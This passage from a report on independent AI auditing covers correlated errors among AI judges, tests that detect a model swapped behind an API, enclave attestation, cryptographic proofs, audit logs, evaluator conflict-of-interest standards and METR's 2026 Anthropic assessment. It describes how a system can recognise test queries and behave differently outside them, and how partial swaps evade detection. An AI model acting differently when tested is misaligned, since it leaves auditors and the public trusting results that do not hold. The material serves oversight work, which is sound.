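A lower correlation helps only if the auditor is also accurate. Suppose a company can choose between an auditor from the same model family, with a 10% miss rate and a correlation of 0.36, and one from another family, with a 15% miss rate and a correlation of 0.26. The chance that both miss is 4.2% with the first auditor and 4.3% with the second, so the company gains nothing by switching families.

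Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found something similar in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, when they tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims. With one type of probe reading the models' hidden layers, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

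### Why the correlation is hard to estimate

An auditor could estimate the correlation between two systems' misses by planting faults and counting how many each system misses. If each misses 100 out of 1,000 and 55 of those misses are shared, the correlation is (0.055 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09 = 0.5. With only 100 planted faults, each system would miss about ten, and every additional shared miss would raise the estimate by 0.11. The estimate also applies only to faults like the planted ones. Two systems might rarely miss the same duplicate invoice but often be misled by the same hidden instruction.

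Ordinary audit results can't replace planted faults, because when two models agree, an auditor without the right answers can't tell whether both are right or both are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues partly solve this by asking two models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, the auditor can tell without an answer key that they share an error. But the check misses the error if both models consistently say that 61 is larger.

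Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation with human labels. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation was 0.39, and the number of independent votes that the panel is worth is:

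effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

At the same correlation, a panel of three judges like the one in Petri 2.0 would be worth 1.7 independent votes. But the correlation may differ in audits, and some of the 51 shared errors may be reasonable answers to questions people disagree on.

An auditor can't assume that models from different vendors make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between the models. It also found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors.

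Even a perfect estimate for two reviewers isn't enough to predict how well a larger panel would do. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two explanations for a correlation of 0.44. A panel of nine misses 4.6% of faults if there are some that no reviewer can catch, but 0.9% if faults only vary in difficulty. The explanations give identical results for two reviewers, so distinguishing them requires panels of at least three.

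### Statistical tests for a swapped model

An auditor that uses different technology can still test the wrong model, because the version under test may differ from the one the public gets, as Meta's entry on Chatbot Arena showed. The auditor can check for this by comparing answers from the public service with answers from a trusted copy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets. The auditor can then shuffle the answers between the sets many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

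Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's released models. A provider may have compressed the model to save memory or made some other change without telling users, so a difference doesn't prove deception.

A dishonest provider can make the test much weaker by using a different model for only some of the answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the test did no better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from a compressed version of the model. Standard benchmarks were little help, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its compressed version scored 77.8%. A provider can also recognise benchmark questions, send them to the genuine model and use a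 cheaper one for all other questions.

Volkswagen similarly installed software in its diesel cars that recognised the official laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on, then reduced them on the road. In 2013, West Virginia University researchers working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens that had passed the laboratory test. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made faulty instruments an unlikely explanation. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

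An AI auditor can imitate the road test by using ordinary customer accounts and asking questions that look like normal use. But the researchers had physical possession of the cars, while a hosted model remains under the company's control and can be changed at any time.

Newer tests need few questions and cost little. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, scores how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. The test adjusts for settings such as temperature, which shift all the answers together, and then counts the answers that are still unusual for that model. It takes 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16 in total, and a few minutes on a graphics chip. When a provider replaced 10% of the answers with another model's, the test detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups, and it wrongly flagged honest providers at most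 7% of the time. In one setup, however, it never detected a 10% swap to the model's previous release. The auditor also needs a copy of the claimed model, which the developers of closed models rarely provide.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about obscure facts to test whether a reseller's service runs the model it claims to offer. It keeps the questions that the official service answers the same way every time, even if wrongly, and checks whether the reseller's service gives the same answers. The test caught all 155 model swaps in an experiment with 16 services and raised no false alarms. In the field, it flagged 7 of 28 resellers' services. Checking a service that claims to offer GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the questions are ready.

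Fang and colleagues treat the developer's official service as genuine, so their test can expose a dishonest reseller but not a developer that gives auditors a special version. An auditor could instead record the tested model's answers and later compare them with the public service's answers. This comparison might still miss an important change, because a developer could weaken a model's safety training without altering its recall of obscure facts.

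### Secure hardware

Statistical tests can only suggest that two models are the same. Stronger evidence can come from a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Before anyone sends it secrets, the enclave can provide evidence of what software it is running, a process called attestation:

1. The chip calculates a hash of the software it has loaded. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if the software changes.
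2. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that only genuine chips have.
3. The auditor and the developer each check the signature and compare the hash with one calculated from the public source code.
4. If both match, the developer sends in the encrypted model and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check that the deployed model is the one that was audited. One enclave publishes the audit result with a hash of the tested model. When a member of the public later sends a question, another enclave checks that the model it has loaded has the same hash before answering.

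Their prototype ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same model cost $2.61 on ordinary processors without an enclave, and an uncompressed version cost $0.12 on a graphics chip. Doing without a graphics chip, which the prototype's enclaves could not use, therefore raised the cost about 22-fold, while the enclave roughly doubled it. Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves. On one, an Nvidia H100, Cai and colleagues found that the enclave reduced a similar model's output by 15% when it handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% when it handled 64.

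In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still thought evaluations that keep both the model and the test questions secret would need large efficiency gains to work for the most advanced models. An earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five rows of test data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) then reported a test on a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The evaluation institute AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute ran private questions on it in an H100 enclave, which hid the questions from Google and the model from the evaluators.

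Most of the researchers work for Google or for OpenMined, which makes the software that managed the exchange. Google owned the model and the cloud service. According to Trask and colleagues, a cloud provider would have to collude with a chip maker to break the enclave's protection. Here the cloud provider was Google, the company being audited, so the auditors had to trust the chip makers. They also had to trust that the chips had no exploitable flaws, and Schnabl and colleagues cite several attacks on earlier enclaves.

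Attestation shows which software ran, not whether the questions were good or the model behaved well. It also doesn't show which model the public gets, unless the public service runs in an enclave too. The evaluator receives overall scores but no transcripts, so a second team can't rescore the individual answers.

### Mathematical proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the secret data it used. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) applies this to evaluation results. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, then attaches to its results a proof that weights matching that hash produced them. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker.

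Producing the proofs used to be very slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an earlier system, zkLLM, on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. One proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check.

Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token for a model with 32 billion parameters. At that rate, proving 1,000 tokens takes 15 to 24 seconds, so an evaluation with 500 answers of that length would take two to three hours on one graphics chip. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM by this measure, partly because it ran on a better chip. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they don't guarantee that the weights stay secret. Another system, FlashProve, keeps them secret and takes a similar amount of time for each parameter that the model uses.

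Proving a single evaluation is practical for some models, but every answer the model later gives the public needs its own proof. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or roughly 13 terabytes for a model with 400 billion parameters.

Companies can save work by proving only a random sample of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies this method to a model's layers and reports one trial on a model with 70 billion parameters. Checking 8 of 80 layers would easily catch a completely different model, but would have only a 10% chance of catching a change to a single layer.

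Even with a complete proof, the developer can still choose which results to publish. It could test 27 variants, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, and prove only the best score.

### Complete logs

Some audits depend on records of what a system has already done, and only the company may have them. The non-profit evaluator METR, for instance, relied partly on company-supplied data in its 2026 assessment inside Anthropic. To make such records harder to falsify, Ghanem and Al-Bander want the company to combine their hashes into a single hash and give it to an outside witness at regular intervals. If someone later edits or deletes a record, the hash recomputed from the records will no longer match the one the witness holds.

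The witness can't tell whether the company left something out before calculating the hash. A genuine record may also cover less than it seems to. When Hillier's company collected readings from 3,413 public web addresses, it excluded 82 because its software might not have read the whole page. In 74 cases, the reading had stopped exactly at the software's limit of about 8 megabytes. A hash of such a reading would be correct but cover only the first part of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the reading finished, which population it came from and what the company excluded.

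An auditor can also test a log by sending requests from ordinary accounts and then checking that they appear in it. If the company's log omits 1% of requests at random, an auditor who sends 200 has an 87% chance of finding that at least one is missing. But a company that deletes only embarrassing conversations would pass this test unless some of the auditor's requests had produced embarrassing answers.

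## AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard for independence

AEF-1, in full *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is a standard that covers auditors' ties to the companies whose models they test, such as the hope of a job there. Secure hardware and signed logs can help an auditor test the right model, but they don't reveal such ties. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, published the standard in December 2025. The non-profit laboratory Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR's staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The invitation to the launch, Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, also lists speakers from AVERI, RAND and SecureBio.

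Evaluators wrote AEF-1, which is meant to regulate their own profession. Accountants and doctors write many of their own rules too, and evaluators know better than most how a developer can put pressure on them. But they also have a reason to write rules that their own organisations already meet.

### Which ties AEF-1 bars

AEF-1 covers independence, access and transparency, and it comes with a checklist. Evaluators answer the questions about themselves, so a completed checklist is a kind of self-certification. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman quotes several of the conditions on independence in a critical review, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), and Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* describes another:

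- Control: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is the company whose model is under test.
- Policy: the evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy.
- Disclosure: "The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation."

The disclosure condition includes specific questions about some ties but not others:

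| Tie | Specific rule in AEF-1 |
|---|---|
| The tested company controls the evaluator | Barred |
| A competitor owns shares in the evaluator | Disclose |
| Someone on the project also works for the tested company or a direct competitor | Disclose |
| A spouse or dependant of someone on the project directly owns shares | Disclose |
| Someone on the project used to work or consult for the company | None |
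| Someone on the project has a job offer from the company | None |
| A brother, sister or friend owns shares | None |
| The evaluator hopes for access to future models | None |
| The evaluator's donors own shares in AI companies | None |

The general duty to disclose potential conflicts also covers ties that no specific question addresses, but evaluators have to recognise those ties as conflicts themselves.

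New York's hiring law disqualifies an auditor over current employment, while AEF-1 apparently lets the evaluator continue after disclosing it. But the New York law doesn't require auditors to disclose their other business with a client, which AEF-1's general duty to disclose would normally cover.

### How Transluce used the standard

In August 2026 Transluce published an AEF-1 disclosure with its evaluation of how chatbots respond to people in a mental health crisis. The evaluation simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 versions of AI models. Judge models then scored the answers for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

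Transluce released information about all three of AEF-1's subjects. On independence, it published a template of the legal agreements it had signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to its policy, it had never carried out a paid evaluation as of November 2026, and it refuses money from funders who want editorial control. Nobody at Transluce may evaluate a developer's systems while working for that developer, or if they, their spouse or their dependant have a significant financial interest in it. This rule is stricter than AEF-1's specific questions, which only ask evaluators to disclose such ties.

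On access, Transluce said that OpenAI and Anthropic had shared anonymised information about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support, which it used to make the simulated users more realistic. The two companies and Google DeepMind also helped it compare their consumer apps with the developer interface that most evaluators test. Transluce could test older models such as GPT-4o only through the developer interface, and warned that these models may have behaved differently in the apps.

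This help was useful, but it came from companies whose models were being tested. If OpenAI and Anthropic had shared unrepresentative information about their users, the simulated conversations might have been unrepresentative too. The evaluation also covered models from Meta, DeepSeek and other developers, and a simulated user modelled on ChatGPT's customers may be less typical of those developers' users.

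Transluce was most open about its evidence. It released the transcripts, more than a million judge scores, descriptions of the invented users and the scoring rules. A team that distrusts Transluce's funding can therefore score the same conversations with a different judge.

Some of the results reflected badly on the companies that had helped. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, made by the three developers that gave special access, reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, compared with about 2% to 36% for the newest models. These results are only weak evidence that the ties had no effect, because a developer may not mind criticism of an old model if the report praises its replacement.

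### The Forum's open letter

In September 2026 several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, and the Forum responded with an open letter. More than 200 people have signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. Frontier AI companies (those building the most advanced models) should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on their findings.
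2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence. The company may remove information only for a limited time, to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
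4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such findings.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

The letter is stricter than AEF-1 about control. AEF-1 prevents OpenAI from controlling an evaluator that tests OpenAI's models, while the letter opposes any frontier AI company owning the evaluator. The letter's condition on other business would rule out the kind of consulting work that Arthur Andersen did for Enron. Its condition on retaliation addresses the fear of losing future access, but the letter doesn't say who would decide whether a company had retaliated or merely chosen a different evaluator.

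The letter has no checklist and doesn't bind anyone. It presents AEF-1 as one example of how to put such conditions into a standard and says that "far more work will be necessary". A developer might also use the exception for intellectual property to cover almost any evidence about how it trains its models.

### Cooling-off periods and assurance levels

In January 2026, a month after AEF-1, Brundage and colleagues proposed stricter rules. Auditors would keep registers of their conflicts of interest and accept limits on other paid work, and people who move between auditors and developers would face cooling-off periods.

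A register can make disclosure more reliable because staff record their ties before anyone knows which will matter. An evaluator who has to record a consulting contract when it begins can't decide two years later that it was too minor to mention. A cooling-off period goes beyond disclosure. Someone who left OpenAI in March might have to wait a year before evaluating its models, and an evaluator who had just tested them might have to wait before joining OpenAI. The second wait makes a job offer less tempting during an evaluation, but it may also discourage people from becoming evaluators.

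Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. They range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the lowest level, AAL-1, as a baseline for all frontier developers, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. It says AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. RockCyber, a blog that summarises the paper, describes AAL-2 as partly feasible.

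According to RockCyber, strong assessments differ from weak ones mainly in whether the assessor had secure access to non-public information. But unless a law or contract guarantees that access, auditors who need more of it also depend more on the developer, which can put them under more pressure.

### Bak-Coleman's objections to the checklist

Bak-Coleman tests AEF-1 on an invented evaluator called Andy. Andy and his sister start an AI company and ask their father to invest. Andy then gives his sister his shares, leaves the company and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, plus equity to replace the shares he gave up. He also fears he would lose future evaluations if he wrote a critical report. He writes a favourable report and takes the job.

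Bak-Coleman points out that no specific question in the checklist would catch any of these conflicts. Andy could answer the questions truthfully without giving readers any hint of the problem. He would still breach AEF-1's general duty if he kept quiet about a job offer from the company under test, which is plainly a potential conflict. But if he did disclose everything, AEF-1 might still let him finish the evaluation.

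The gap is clearest for past and future jobs. The checklist asks whether anyone on the project works for the tested company or a direct competitor at the same time. Bak-Coleman gives three examples of what this can miss:

- One evaluator in METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI, and whom OpenAI lists as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o, later co-authored Transluce's mental health evaluation, which covered GPT-4o.
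- A former OpenAI employee joined METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI. His recent employment does not appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist.

METR's "No" was correct, and Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own report, so METR revealed more than the question required. A reader would have to search personal websites and other documents to find the two people's past ties to OpenAI. Bak-Coleman doesn't show that any of these ties changed a finding.

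Medical and scientific journals limit how far back authors must disclose past work. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* asks for competing interests from the 48 months before submission. A similar question in AEF-1 would probably have covered both people with past ties to OpenAI. Bak-Coleman also notes that the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about a page long. AEF-1 is around 19 pages, and almost all of its 39 references are about AI. Around a third cite the Forum's own authors.

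AEF-1 bars only the company under test from controlling the evaluator, so a competitor could control it. Suppose OpenAI owned most of an evaluator that was testing Anthropic's models. The evaluator would have to disclose the shareholding but could still meet AEF-1's condition on control, even though its owner would profit from a damaging report. Bak-Coleman mentions a current case, Goodfire, an evaluator that OpenAI chose in November 2026 and in which Anthropic had invested. The investment alone doesn't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

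The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. They also treat a tie to a competing drug or device maker as relevant. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

AEF-1's specific rule on family shareholdings is also narrow. It covers shares that a spouse or dependant owns directly, but not those of a sister, friend or close colleague. Any list of relationships will leave someone out, and evaluators can't investigate the savings of everyone they know. Many wouldn't know what shares a brother owns. It would be more practical to ask them to report any interest they know of that an outsider might expect to influence them.

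Disclosure works less well for conflicts of interest over future access. Almost every outside evaluator hopes that developers will let it test their next models. If every report disclosed this, readers still couldn't tell which evaluators had let it influence their findings. Guaranteed access would help more, for example through a contract that covers several models and doesn't let the developer cancel if it dislikes the first report.

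### The donors and the revolving door

Evaluators turn to philanthropy partly to avoid charging the companies they test. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, expected to give $200,000 to $5 million for projects lasting six months to two years under a call on evaluating AI capabilities with an April 2025 deadline. But Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small to build a lasting system on. Companies sometimes provide non-cash support, and METR acknowledges that several have given it access to models and tokens for running them.

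Bak-Coleman's first post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), argues that charitable money doesn't make evaluators independent if the donors have stakes in AI companies. It traces links between AI companies, billionaires who invest in them, charities and the Forum's members. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good and has long funded work on AI risk.

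Staff also move between AI developers, donors and evaluators. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for the donor organisation Longview Philanthropy. A METR board member was previously a founding adviser at Transluce. Bak-Coleman accepts there are exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, and says the map of connections is incomplete.

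In 2025, Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all in unrestricted donations, and nothing directly from the companies. The 32% is well above the 10% or 15% of revenue from a single client that raises concern in other professions. Donations from many individuals are less dangerous than fees from one client, because their employer can't cancel them all at once. But the donors may share a financial interest in Anthropic's success, and Transluce's policy doesn't give the number of donors. Transluce would have more reason to fear offending them if two people gave the 32% than if 200 did.

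The figures also leave out some donors with an interest in the results. Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if the person worked there when making the donation. The 32% would therefore exclude someone who left Anthropic a month before donating and still owned shares, or an outside investor who had never worked there. This supports Bak-Coleman's complaint that AEF-1 allows donors to have undisclosed stakes, although a large stake could fall under the general duty if the evaluator knew about it.

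Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares or changed their minds. Those facts would matter, since a former employee with no shares has less to gain from a good result and may even be hostile to the old employer. But Bak-Coleman is also concerned with how the arrangement looks, and quotes METR's own test for conflicts, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman suggests imagining BP and Shell in place of the AI companies, with a charity funded by their investors paying for the inspectors.

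The comparison is a good test of appearances, but it is little evidence of the size of any bias. People involved in the Forum responded to the first post by directing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. The standard answers the charge that the Forum had ignored conflicts of interest, but not the charge about donors. Bak-Coleman replied in the second post.

### When disclosure is enough

Few people can run a difficult evaluation of a frontier model, and many of them learned how at an AI company. This is a good argument against banning everyone with past ties to one. Suppose an evaluator has eight suitable researchers, one of whom recently left Anthropic and two of whom recently left OpenAI. If researchers couldn't evaluate a former employer, seven could test Anthropic's models. If they also couldn't evaluate their former employer's competitors, only five could.

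The shortage of experts does not justify leaving past ties out of the checklist. Three of the eight researchers could add a line about their former jobs, and all eight could still take part. Such disclosures could close most of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found, with almost no effort.

A job offer deserves a stricter rule than a past job, because the company can still withdraw an offer after an unfavourable report, whereas it has already paid a former employee's salary. Barring people with pending offers is also less disruptive, since they can sit out one evaluation and then return to work, or postpone the job talks until the report is out. Where nobody else has the necessary skills, the evaluator could follow the cardiologists' example. The person with the offer could run the tests while colleagues interpret the results and decide what to publish.

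Disclosure works less well for a tie that almost every evaluator has. A reader who dislikes one evaluator's donors can turn to another evaluator, but this doesn't help if both depend on the same donors. Readers also can't easily correct for the tie. Transluce got 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees, but a reader can't tell from that figure whether to raise Claude's reported failure rate by a tenth, double it or leave it alone.

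Readers have a better remedy when they can check the work. A critic can look for lenient scoring of Claude directly in Transluce's transcripts, whatever the donors' motives. An evaluator who works inside a company with confidential records usually can't publish such evidence, so the public has to rely much more on that person's judgement. It would make sense to treat more ties as disqualifying for embedded evaluators than for those who publish all their evidence, but AEF-1's specific question about jobs is the same for both.

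Stricter rules would also need someone to enforce them, because readers of a checklist rarely know when an evaluator has left out a tie. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes AI companies, wants professional associations to check applicants before admitting them, investigate complaints and expel members where appropriate. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. Either kind of body could take complaints from people like Bak-Coleman, though an association run by evaluators would have to judge its own members.

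## METR's assessment inside Anthropic in 2026

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It was not an audit of model behaviour, but its working conditions are unusually well documented and provide a practical test of several concerns behind AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard. METR took no fee and had deep access to internal data, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the published report.

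### How METR worked

METR carried out the assessment at Anthropic's invitation from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment, puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and the computing power Anthropic uses for training. METR called this access "unprecedented", according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

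Two weeks before the work ended, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six people company equipment and a place to work.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR seems to meet this test. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could operate without Anthropic's support. Anthropic did give METR free tokens for running its models. METR used them mostly to analyse data, so it probably analysed Anthropic's records partly with Anthropic's own model, Claude.

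Anthropic also kept some control over the scope. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. A right to redact findings can't explain this gap, because there was no finding to redact. Readers know about the dropped check only because METR reported it.

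### How much faster Anthropic was improving its models

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani note METR's caution that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. METR said the uncertainty was high and that it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. The range is the team's judgement, although the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) calls it a confidence interval in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

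The estimate does have a statistical part, which uses an index called AECI. This is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with which Epoch AI combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how quickly the scores rose in two periods:

acceleration = yearly rise since October 2025 ÷ yearly rise before October 2025

Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Analysis | Acceleration |
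|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

A value of 1.9 would mean that Anthropic made almost two years of its earlier progress in a single year, while 1.1 would mean it had barely sped up. The confidence interval reflects the random error in one analysis, so the first row alone makes the result look more precise than it is.

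The result depends as much on the earlier period as on the recent one. If Anthropic's models gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year since, progress accelerated by a factor of 1.9. If the early scores were misleading and the models had actually gained 13.5 points a year in that period, the factor would be only 1.4. METR offers an error like this as one explanation for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the Anthropic series might be the better guide to real progress. METR also warns that Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more of the benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure.

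Anthropic compiled both the index and the internal data behind these figures. METR chose how to analyse them, but any mistake in Anthropic's records could carry over into the figures.

METR then guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace of progress doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times its earlier level without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors unrelated to AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

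METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". It also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding back progress.

### What Anthropic could remove

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report without METR's consent. In return, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed information and whether any finding depended significantly on it. These disclosures are part of the approach to risk assessment that METR published in October 2026.

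METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

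A few weeks earlier, METR had published a review of another part of Anthropic's work under terms that gave the company more power, as Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it entirely. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its feedback. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

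The difference is probably due more to what each team studied than to the terms. Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of a risk report. The later team studied how quickly the company was improving its methods, which a competitor would want to know.

A veto is more dangerous than a redaction right. If Anthropic had blocked a damaging review, readers might not have learned that it existed. Under the November terms, they at least know that evidence is missing.

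### What an outsider could reproduce

METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld evidence included key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress (better methods that get more out of the same computing power). METR also did not publish separate figures for individual stages of training.

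The findings therefore differ in how far an outsider could check them:

| Finding | What METR could publish | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is about twice as fast | The estimate, its range and reasons it could be wrong | Check the public part of the argument |
| AECI rose 1.9 times as fast | The result, its interval and the alternatives | Try a similar calculation with Epoch AI's public index |
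| The figure is 1.4 with all developers' models | The result and two explanations | Look for the same pattern in public scores |
| Perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI | The guess and its uncertainty | Very little |
| Training compute is not the cause | The conclusion | Very little without Anthropic's records |
| No bottleneck is in sight | The conclusion, without important details | Very little |

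Even the second and third rows do not amount to reproduction. Epoch AI's index differs from Anthropic's, so a different result would not show that METR had made a mistake. To reproduce the assessment strictly, another team would need the same internal data, which only Anthropic can provide.

The method might be easier to apply to other developers. If another developer keeps a similar index, an evaluator could compare its growth before and after October 2025 in the same way. But comparing the results between companies would mean little if one company's index contained harder benchmarks or its records began at a different time.

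In July 2026, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used only public information to estimate how coding agents had affected a researcher's output. Kwa started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and applied several standard economic models. All of the models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output.

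Anyone can redo Kwa's calculation or reject its assumptions. For example, if AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase is really fourfold. Others at METR disagreed with the conclusion, and Claude had checked the mathematics, but no second person had. The estimate also measures something different from the November assessment. A researcher who produces twice as much doesn't necessarily make models improve twice as fast, because progress may also depend on computing power and on whether ideas work out. To study the company's progress more directly, METR needed Anthropic's internal records, which readers can't see.

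More access does not by itself make an assessment reproducible. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

### The two versions of Anthropic's Risk Report

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote in private. In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report assessing the dangers of its own models. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in the report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

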